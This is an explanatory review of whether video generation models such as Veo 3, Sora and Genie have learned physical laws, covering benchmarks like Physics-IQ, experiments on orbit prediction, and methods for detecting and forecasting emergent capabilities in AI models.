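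A model's score could depend as much on the criterion for success as on the video. In one test, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person retrieved it with a tool in 11 of the 12 videos, but in 10 of those the tool passed through the glass. The success rate is 92% or 8%, depending on whether passing through the glass counts as failure. Wiedemer and colleagues report both figures, but the other ratings would have been more convincing if they had come from independent judges who didn't know what the researchers hoped to find.

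The list of 62 tasks shows that Veo 3's skills are varied, but it doesn't show what share of visual tasks the model can do, because the number of tasks attempted is unknown. Wiedemer and colleagues count any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. Every task on the list meets this standard except interpreting inkblots, which has no right answer. A separate appendix covers the tasks Veo 3 failed, which include tying a knot, folding a T-shirt, finding a word in a grid of letters and solving a set of equations on a blackboard. Wiedemer and colleagues measured no physics tasks because other researchers had already built tests for those.

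### Where these products stood in late 2026

OpenAI no longer offers Sora. It released Sora 2, with synchronised sound, in September 2025, but announced in March 2026 that it would close the product. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora was using a lot of computing power when OpenAI wanted to concentrate on fewer projects. Competition may have been another reason, as Sora 2 Pro then ranked 19th on a leaderboard of video generators, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The app closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for developers' access.

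OpenAI told Axios that Sora's team would keep working on simulating the world after the product ended, now to help build robots. Sora may return under another owner. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) summarises an October article in The Information, which reported that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that makes film-production tools. Bill Peebles, an author of the 2024 report, co-founded the start-up. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights.

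In April 2026 Google made Veo 3.1 available free in Google Vids, its video editor, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemma 4 Open Models For Agentic Workflow* (2026). In May it introduced Gemini Omni, a family of models that make and edit video from text, pictures, sound or other video, as LatestLY's *Gemini Omni Launched* (2026) reports. Wiedemer and colleagues tested a 2025 preview of Veo 3, so Google's current models would probably score higher.

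The idea of a world simulator has moved to products in which the user can act. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) defines a world model as one that predicts both how an environment changes and how actions affect it. Sora and Veo 3 predict how an environment changes, but a viewer can't act in it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, lets a user walk through a generated scene and change it in real time. TechRadar's *Google Genie 3 lets you create 3D worlds* describes a demonstration in which someone paints stripes on a wall, looks away, and finds the stripes still there when they look back.

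Google then released Genie 4 to a small group of testers on 27 October 2026 and to subscribers to its most expensive AI plan on 18 November. It adds sound, talking characters, and more realistic collisions and air flow. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, but Google's own page gives about one minute of continuous use, according to Mynavi News. At the same time, Google extended Genie 3 sessions to three minutes, longer than Genie 4 allows. Google acknowledges that objects in Genie 4 drift or change over long sessions and that complex physics and readable text remain unsolved, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Genie 4, An AI That Builds Interactive Worlds With Sound* (2026).

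Genie is weaker evidence of unexpected breadth than Sora or Veo 3 because Google built it to simulate environments, so its developers were aiming for results such as a wall that keeps its paint. It is also even harder to tell what the video model contributes. Google, quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026), says that Gemini rewrites the user's prompts to suit the scene and "monitors and steers the scene" between prompts. In one demonstration, a simulated humanoid robot plays checkers. Gemini 4 Argon divides the game into steps and passes them to Genie 4 as text while the video is running, so any skill at checkers may come from Gemini.

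## Whether video models have learned how the physical world works

OpenAI called Sora a step towards simulating the physical world, but a simulator has to do more than produce plausible video. The 2025 survey *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* defines a physical world model as a digital engine that simulates real-world dynamics "according to intrinsic physical laws". A row of falling dominoes illustrates three abilities that would justify the term.

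A simulator should predict correctly in new situations, such as a row of dominoes with a spacing that was not in its training data. It should also respond correctly to interventions. If someone puts a rubber duck in the middle of the row, the dominoes beyond the duck should stay standing. It should also be consistent over time, so that a fallen domino is still down when the camera returns to it.

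Realistic pictures don't establish any of these. A ball that falls at two-thirds of the correct speed can look fine, and a single clip doesn't show what the model would have done in a different scene. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. Every frame produced by Runway Gen 3, a commercial video generator, looked realistic, but a candle appeared from nowhere when the flame touched the water, and the match lit it.

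Text prompts also make results harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a model shows an apple falling, it may be following the scene's dynamics or just the user's description. A good test therefore has to describe the set-up without revealing the outcome.

### Testing models on motion they had not seen

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what Sora or Veo 3 was trained on, so it is hard to tell which situations are new to them. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by training their own models on simulated video. These models had 22.5 to 456 million weights and the same general design as Sora.

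In the simplest experiments, coloured balls moved at a steady speed, collided, or fell in a curve under gravity. The model received the first three frames, which is enough to work out a ball's velocity, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. A program then measured the velocities in the result. For $N$ balls and a set $T$ of usable frames, the error is the average gap between the generated velocity $v$ and the correct one $\hat{v}$:

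$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat{v}_t^i\right|$$

For steady motion within the training range, a model with 310 million weights and 3 million training videos had an error of 0.012. This was almost perfect, since the measuring program had an error of 0.010 even on the correct videos. With sizes and speeds outside the range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More training videos didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

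New combinations of familiar objects gave much better results. Here Kang and colleagues used a simulator with eight kinds of object, including jars, bars and balls, that fall and hit one another. Each scene contained a red ball and four of the eight kinds, which gives 70 possible combinations. They held back ten for testing, trained their largest model on some or all of the others, and had people mark the videos that looked physically wrong:

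| Combinations in training | Training videos | Wrong, familiar combinations | Wrong, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should add variety to the training data instead of just adding more of it. That is plausible, but their experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity, because the number of videos rose with the number of combinations. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations got 24% of the new ones wrong.

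### A worked example with a missing velocity

In one experiment on how the models handle unfamiliar inputs, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on slow balls, with velocities from 1.0 to 1.25, and fast ones, from 3.75 to 4.0. They then gave it the first frames of videos of balls moving at speeds in between.

Suppose the ball moves at 2.0 and one frame is the unit of time. In the three frames the model receives, the ball is at positions 0, 2 and 4. With nothing to slow it down, it should continue at the same speed. A model that falls back on its training videos will instead slow the ball to about 1.25 or speed it up to about 3.75:

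| Frame | Correct position | Drifts to the slow group | Drifts to the fast group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (given) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.25 | 7.75 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 13 | 24 | 16.5 | 41.5 |

The positions are idealised, but the model did tend to shift in-between speeds towards the slow or fast group. Each video would look like an ordinary rolling ball, and the mistake shows only when someone compares the speed before and after the third frame.

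Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based", meaning that the model imitates the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. In another experiment, they trained a model on fast balls moving in both directions, then tested it on slow balls, some of which suddenly reversed direction. A slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left, so "most similar" cannot simply mean closest in velocity.

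Colour had the most influence on which examples the models imitated, followed by size, velocity and shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball, and it did the equivalent in all 1,400 test cases. Motamed and colleagues saw something similar in Google's Lumiere, which was trained on real video. When they gave it a clip of a red pool table, it immediately turned the table green, the more common colour.

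But the models did more than copy their training videos. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap in the training speeds, or filled in part of it without adding more videos, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. It also predicted collisions well at combinations of speeds between those in its training data. A model that could only reproduce the nearest training example would have failed both tests. The trained model could also combine events it had seen only in separate videos, for example by showing a collision followed by a bounce off a wall. The models therefore seem to have learned to fill in between known cases, but not to have learned a rule that works beyond them.

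Missing visual information probably doesn't explain the failures. According to the project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, giving a model the starting state as numbers didn't reduce its error outside the training range, and describing the state in words increased it considerably. Fine detail was an exception, since the models sometimes couldn't determine whether a ball was a pixel too wide to fit through a gap.

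These experiments are the clearest evidence against the claim that scale alone produces a simulator, but the models were tiny and most were trained on only one kind of motion. If a commercial model is trained on a large share of the world's video, everyday speeds may rarely fall outside the range in its training data, so it could be accurate in most ordinary scenes without having learned any physical law.

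### Predicting real experiments

Physics-IQ, which Motamed and colleagues built mostly at Google DeepMind, tests commercial models on videos of real events. The researchers staged 66 experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles, which produced 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a description of the scene, and has to generate the next five seconds. Some experiments come in contrasting versions, such as dominoes with and without a duck in the way, or a pillow with either a kettlebell or a sheet of paper dropped on it.

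Four measures compare the generated video with the real one. Three concern movement: where it happens, where and when it happens, and where and how much of it happens. The fourth is the average squared difference between pixels. Two recordings of the same experiment never match exactly, so a generated video scores 100 if it matches the real one as closely as the two real takes match each other.

In the original test, in January 2025, Google's VideoPoet scored highest of eight systems, with 29.5. Sora scored lowest, with 10.0, although its videos were the most realistic. Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of videos, one real and one generated, and asked which was generated. It identified Sora's videos 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and those of Lumiere, which came second on physics, 86.9% of the time.

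Across the eight systems, the more realistic ones did slightly worse on physics, if anything, with a correlation of −0.46. With so few systems, any correlation weaker than about 0.71 could easily be chance, so there could still be a moderate link in either direction. Sora also lost points for a reason unrelated to physics, because it often cut to another shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera. The result shows that a model can produce very realistic video and still predict badly, but it doesn't establish that realism and physics performance are unrelated.

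### Corrections and newer scores

The benchmark had faults of its own. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear or incorrect descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos, and 59 contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the stray movement, and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. If $v$ is the model's result on a measure and $r$ is the result for the two real takes, the score for one video is

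$$s=\frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1,\frac{r_{\text{pixel}}}{v_{\text{pixel}}}\right)+\sum_{\text{movement}}\min\left(1,\frac{v}{r}\right)\right]$$

Suppose the real takes overlap by 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60 on the three movement measures and have a pixel error of 0.002. If the model's video gets 0.35, 0.10, 0.24 and 0.008, the four ratios are 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25, and the score is about 34 out of 100. That is typical of the six models Rädsch and colleagues tested, all of which started from a single frame:

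| Model | Original test | Corrected test | Where | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 | 52.7 | 21.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 20.5 |
| Cosmos3-N | 21.7 | 29.1 | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 | 38.6 | 16.4 |

The last two columns are parts of the corrected score. All six models were better at predicting where something would move than at predicting both where and when. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a generated ball can roll along the right path at the wrong speed.

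Sora 2's score on the original test fell from 42.8 in October 2025, soon after its release, to 12.7 by April 2026. The first Sora had scored 10.0. Better prompts raised Sora 2's later score a lot by stopping unwanted camera movement, but it remained far below the October result. Rädsch and colleagues don't explain the decline, and the October score comes from a single run. If OpenAI changed the service, the scores reflect the state of the product on a given day as much as what the model learned from video.

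*StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports the highest of the newer scores, 45.5 for its own model on the corrected test. That score ranked first among 17 models as of 16 September 2026. The model's developers trained it with structured captions and records of robot actions. They also report that captions focused on physics improved two other models more than ordinary captions did. This is real progress, but it is weaker evidence that models learn physics from ordinary video, because the developers were deliberately trying to improve the model's physics.

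The test behind the 45.5 score can mark down a video that shows a different but physically possible outcome, and it doesn't check whether energy or momentum stays constant, so the score isn't the percentage of physics that a model understands. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tests physical laws more directly, with 40 tasks in areas including mechanics, optics, fluids and electromagnetism. It first checks whether the objects in the generated video stay identifiable from frame to frame, then measures quantities such as positions and angles and checks whether they obey the relevant law. Across eight models, it found a gap between this visual consistency and performance on the physical tests, so a video can keep its objects identifiable and still get the physics wrong.

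### Veo 3 on visual reasoning

Solving a maze or folding a cube also requires a model to predict the results of its own steps. Wiedemer and colleagues reported that Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts. A month later, in October 2025, Guo, Chen and colleagues tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* and judged it not yet reliable on its own. Their benchmark is called MME-CoF, after "chain-of-frame" reasoning.

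Five experts chose cases from existing tests and wrote prompts that specified the task without hinting at the answer. Veo 3 made six videos for each case, and the researchers rated the results good, moderate or bad. Its performance depended heavily on how complicated the task was:

| Kind of task | Where Veo 3 succeeded | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding details | Large, distinct objects | Small or hidden objects, cluttered scenes |
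| Following a path | Short routes with few branches | Long routes, abstract rules for movement |
| Spatial relations | Simple layouts | Depth, changes of viewpoint |
| Solid geometry | Some basic transformations | Complex ones, where parts were misaligned or passed through each other |

In one task, Veo 3 had to show a printer being picked up and put somewhere else, but it often failed to identify the printer and sometimes added one that wasn't there. More generally, Guo and colleagues found that Veo 3 kept motion coherent over short periods but was weak at long chains of cause and effect. They also tested Sora 2, Kling and Seedance, and most models showed limited reasoning across all the categories.

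The two studies of Veo 3 disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If Veo 3 solves a typical small maze about one time in seven, as its best-of-ten score implies, the chance that six attempts at one maze all fail is

$$(1-0.14)^6\approx 0.40$$

Guo and colleagues would then record no successes for about 40% of such mazes, although Veo 3 can sometimes solve them. Their cases were also few and hand-picked, and the wording of a prompt can greatly change Veo 3's results. MME-CoF is therefore good evidence that users can't depend on Veo 3 for these tasks, but weaker evidence that the model lacks the abilities altogether.

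### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Optimists argue that predicting what comes next forces a model to learn why it happens. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, using planets instead of video. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very accurately from their geometry, but it took Isaac Newton's laws to explain them and to solve other problems about moving objects. The researchers asked whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also have learned Newton's laws.

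They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Next, they fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

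$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

A model that already represented masses and distances should have learned this easily from a few examples. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five separate samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

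$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which ignores the distance and one of the masses. When they used the same method on a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time. The strange formulas needn't be rules that the transformer really uses, since a search for a formula will return something even if the predictions are erratic. But they do show that it had not settled on one law that works everywhere.

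Vafa and colleagues found a possible reason in Othello. They took a model trained to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. Its boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The model had learned little more about the board than it needed to predict the next move. A video model could similarly learn just enough physics to get the next frames roughly right.

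### A reply from simpler design changes

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together in space. It learned this only partly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate a force.

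Liu, Sanborn and colleagues gave their transformer continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise to the positions in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these two changes, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. It found Newtonian forces only after a third change, which limited it to the most recent positions. A short memory is enough for Newton's method. If $\Delta t$ is a short time step, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the sun's mass, the next position is approximately

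$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-GM\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The formula uses only the last two positions. A model given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse to it without computing the force.

This answers the strongest version of the criticism, because a model trained only to predict did find the force. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for and chose a restriction that suited it. Sora-style video models avoid the problem with bins because they work with continuous values, but the models that Kang and colleagues built process all the frames of a clip at once, which is closer to the arrangement that led to curve-fitting.

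### What would settle the disagreement

Some of the people who documented the failures are optimistic. Three Physics-IQ researchers also worked on the Veo 3 study, which emphasises how much Veo 3 improved on Veo 2 in a short time. Motamed and colleagues expect that predicting frames could lead to much better physical understanding, and they point out that language models learn grammar just by predicting text. They also note that most models already got some experiments right. For example, VideoPoet accurately showed paint smearing across glass.

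Critics reply that a model can get better at predicting appearances without learning physical laws. *World Models*, a survey from June 2026, concludes that video models capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling, but don't enforce the laws themselves. Motamed and colleagues set out another objection, that a model that only watches can't intervene and so can't easily tell causes from coincidences. Ordinary video weakens this objection because it is full of people pushing, dropping and breaking things, though the model still can't choose an experiment that would resolve an ambiguity.

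Critics should change their minds if video models pass Kang and colleagues' test outside the training range. With a standard design and no special restrictions, the velocity error would have to fall from around 0.4 towards 0.01 as the models and their training data grew. Correctly showing the effect of a change to a scene would be almost as persuasive, provided the prompt didn't describe the outcome. A model would have to show the dominoes stopping at the duck and all of them falling when the duck is absent, and get many such pairs right for objects that rarely appear together. *CRONOS* (2026) and *PhysResponse* (2026) are recent benchmarks for this kind of comparison.

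Optimists should change their view if video kept getting more realistic over several generations of models while scores on these paired tests stayed flat. Their case would also weaken if scores improved only because of physics captions, robot data or built-in restrictions, and the gains disappeared when researchers removed those and trained on the same amount of ordinary video.

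## Methods for finding skills a model was not trained for

The experiments described so far mostly began with someone who already suspected a particular skill. A developer with a new model has a harder problem, because the model may have skills that nobody has thought of testing. Researchers use seven main methods:

| Method | What they need | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing training data | The data, and a way to recognise demonstrations of a task | How many demonstrations the model saw |
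| Testing a series of models | Several sizes, or copies saved during training | How the skill changes as models improve |
| Scoring probabilities | The probability the model gives to the correct answer | Whether it is improving before its answers are right |
| Searching over prompts | Many wordings of the same task | The best score, and how much it depends on wording |
| Light fine-tuning | Worked examples, often a few hundred | How little training the skill requires |
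| Removing data and retraining | A filter and another training run | How much the removed data contributed |
| Automated search | A model that invents and scores tasks | A list of successes and failures |

Any of these methods can miss a skill the model has (a false negative) or attribute to it a skill that it lacks or that another part of the system supplied (a false positive).

### Auditing the training data

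An audit of the training data is the only one of these methods that can start before the model exists. It produces a list of tasks the model might learn, but GPT-2's poor French shows that a model can be trained on demonstrations of a task without learning it well.

An audit of training data finds only the examples its search program recognises. Briakou and colleagues' search, for example, missed translations shorter than a sentence. A skill may also develop without any examples of it in the data, so an audit that finds none doesn't rule the skill out. Most developers of leading models keep their training data private, so outsiders can rarely audit it.

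### Testing a series of models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones don't. It collects dozens of examples in which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then much better. GPT-3's arithmetic, for example, began to improve at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion on the same problems, so the threshold doesn't depend only on the task.

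Ganguli and colleagues give two more examples. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%. A series of Google models improved very little on a set of programming problems over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of them at 68 billion weights to 13% at 138 billion.

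Testing a series of increasingly large models can also miss a skill if the series ends too early. With one example in its prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model's design or its next-token objective might be the reason. But Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and no major change in design.

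Training models of many sizes is expensive, so researchers also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size. Checkpoints from one training run can therefore stand in for models of different sizes, at least if the data, tokeniser and design stay the same.

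Scores on eight of the tests improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, scores stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2. This illustrates Ganguli and colleagues' contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable skills. A developer could have forecast when a model would reach a loss of 2.2, but not that its scores on those four tests would then begin to rise above chance.

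### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Under exact-match scoring, an answer counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent, its accuracy on answers of $L$ tokens is

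$$\text{accuracy} = p^L$$

For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability per token | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |

As a model's probability of getting each token right rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its accuracy on ten-token answers rises from about 3% to 35%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from three to one. Small tests exaggerate the jump. A model with a probability of 0.5 per token gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test.

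Tokens in a real answer are not independent, since one mistake in a sum can cause another, but the formula gave roughly the right pattern for GPT-3 models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested these models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct those answers, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on accuracy.

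"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines sudden jumps in performance that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% occurred under two kinds of scoring, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, which gives no credit unless the correct option is the model's first choice. This is weaker evidence that the scoring causes the jumps if most of the tasks use those scores anyway. The paper's experiments with image models are more persuasive, because they produced a jump at will by counting a success only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

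Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported jumps are illusions. All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice, because a program with one wrong token may not run.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already found the scoring explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long, exactly correct answer. But multiple-choice accuracy still has a threshold, so measuring the probability that the model assigns to the correct option is a better test. Du and colleagues did this for MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, and found that the probability stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose.

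They also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps by LaMDA disappear. For a question with $C$ options, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{j=1}^{C}(y_j-\hat{y}_j)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the model's probability for option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the Brier score began to improve before the threshold, but this doesn't have to mean that the models knew more.

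Suppose a model picks one of four options at random, gives it a probability of 0.7 and gives the others 0.1 each. Its Brier score is 0.12 when the pick is right and 1.32 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.02. If it instead gives every option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide a real jump in knowledge.

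*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also reports jumps in a probability-based score on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Some jumps may come from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve. This proves that jumps are possible, but not that they are common in ordinary language tasks.

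Averages can also make a sudden change look gradual. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), training runs that differ only in their random seed can split into two groups, which is easy to miss in an average over all the runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) seems right to conclude that scoring explains some jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, on single examples, and inside models during training. Researchers should measure probabilities because they can reveal progress that accuracy hides, but a flat probability doesn't guarantee that the next model will lack the skill.

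Even a rising probability of the correct answer may not help to forecast accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to changes in the probabilities of the incorrect options. For example, if a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.04 but raises that of an incorrect option from 0.01 to 0.05, it switches from the correct answer to the incorrect one.

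"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" examines five model families on 12 multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was measured relative to the other options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation, so a forecast of test performance also needs to predict the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

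For tasks without answer options, researchers can measure very low success rates by having a model attempt each question many times. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, PassUntil, which Hu and colleagues used with small models to predict success on individual questions.

### Searching over prompts

A poor prompt is the most common cause of false negatives in the cases covered here. PaLM translated much better when prompts gave each language's name in that language, and rewording an instruction changed Veo 3's symmetry scores by up to 64 points. A search for better prompts can show that a model has a skill, but if the search fails, an untried prompt might still work.

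Searching for a good prompt can also produce false positives. If a model guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions and researchers try ten prompts, each giving an independent set of guesses, the best prompt will score about 58% on average. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. GPT-3 scored about 55% on the practice portion of Word in Context with several examples in its prompt, but Wei and colleagues report that this gain over chance disappeared on the test portion.

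The best prompt may also depend on the model's size. In Wei and colleagues' examples, asking for written reasoning steps helped with mathematics problems only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. A researcher who chose prompts by testing them on a small model might have rejected the one that worked best on a larger model.

A model may pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a critique that many apparent abilities result only from such learning. The model is still doing the task, so this isn't a false positive in the usual sense, but it doesn't show that the model could do the task from an instruction alone. Testing the model without the examples would show whether it can.

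### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reveal a skill that prompting misses. If a model improves greatly after training on a few hundred examples, it probably already had much of the ability required for the task. But the examples may instead have taught it the skill or a shortcut. For example, a model that always gives the most common answer in the GSM8K training examples gets 2.6% right without doing any mathematics.

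Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to forecast skills that models don't have yet. They started with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, at 3 billion weights. These checkpoints had near-trivial scores on four tests. Fine-tuned checkpoints began to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning earlier in training, and more examples moved this point earlier still. The researchers modelled the score as

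$$\text{score} = A\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

where $L$ is the model's loss before fine-tuning, $B$ is the score from guessing, $A$ is the rate of improvement and $E$ is the loss at which improvement starts. They then fitted a curve for how $E$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ come from the fine-tuning results. Setting $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues checked four forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and all were within 0.1 of the actual loss.

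They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would work. The table compares the compute behind the first model to beat chance with the compute behind the most advanced checkpoint that the forecast needed:

| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
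| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is slightly overstated, because a forecast made with somewhat more compute narrowly failed. Even a fourfold lead is short for this field, since GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. Snell and colleagues contrast this lead with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which worked with a 1,000-fold lead but only for skills that smaller models already showed.

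They also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which even Llama 2 with 70 billion weights solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a larger Llama 2 would begin to improve at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because Meta never released a Llama 2 of that size.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning uncovers a hidden skill or speeds up learning that would have happened anyway. Their forecasting method can work in either case. But someone has to name the skill and collect examples of it first, so it can't find a skill that nobody has thought of.

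### Removing data and looking for early signs

Removing data and retraining gives the best evidence of where a skill came from, as the translation experiments showed. It is also the most expensive method, so researchers usually do it with small models, which may depend on the removed data more than large ones do. An imperfect filter can also leave enough demonstrations in the training data to hide the effect of removing the rest.

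Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, removed training data to create models that couldn't learn induction, and then counted false alarms. Induction means noticing that a sequence is repeating and copying what came next the first time. In small transformers, an attention head that attends to the previous token usually forms before induction appears.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed. The skill appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the attention head gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. The head gave no false alarms in 15 models that couldn't learn the skill because their data had no repetition or they had only one layer.

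Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for something other than induction. The simple rule gave false alarms for all ten models that couldn't learn induction. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying, gave none. These results come from one researcher's preprint about tiny models. The method also works only if someone already knows which internal change comes before the skill.

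### Automated search for unlisted skills

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes an attempt to find skills that nobody had listed. One language model, the "scientist", invents tasks and writes programs to present and score them. It discards tasks too similar to earlier ones. A second model, the "subject", attempts each remaining task several times, and the system records consistent successes and failures.

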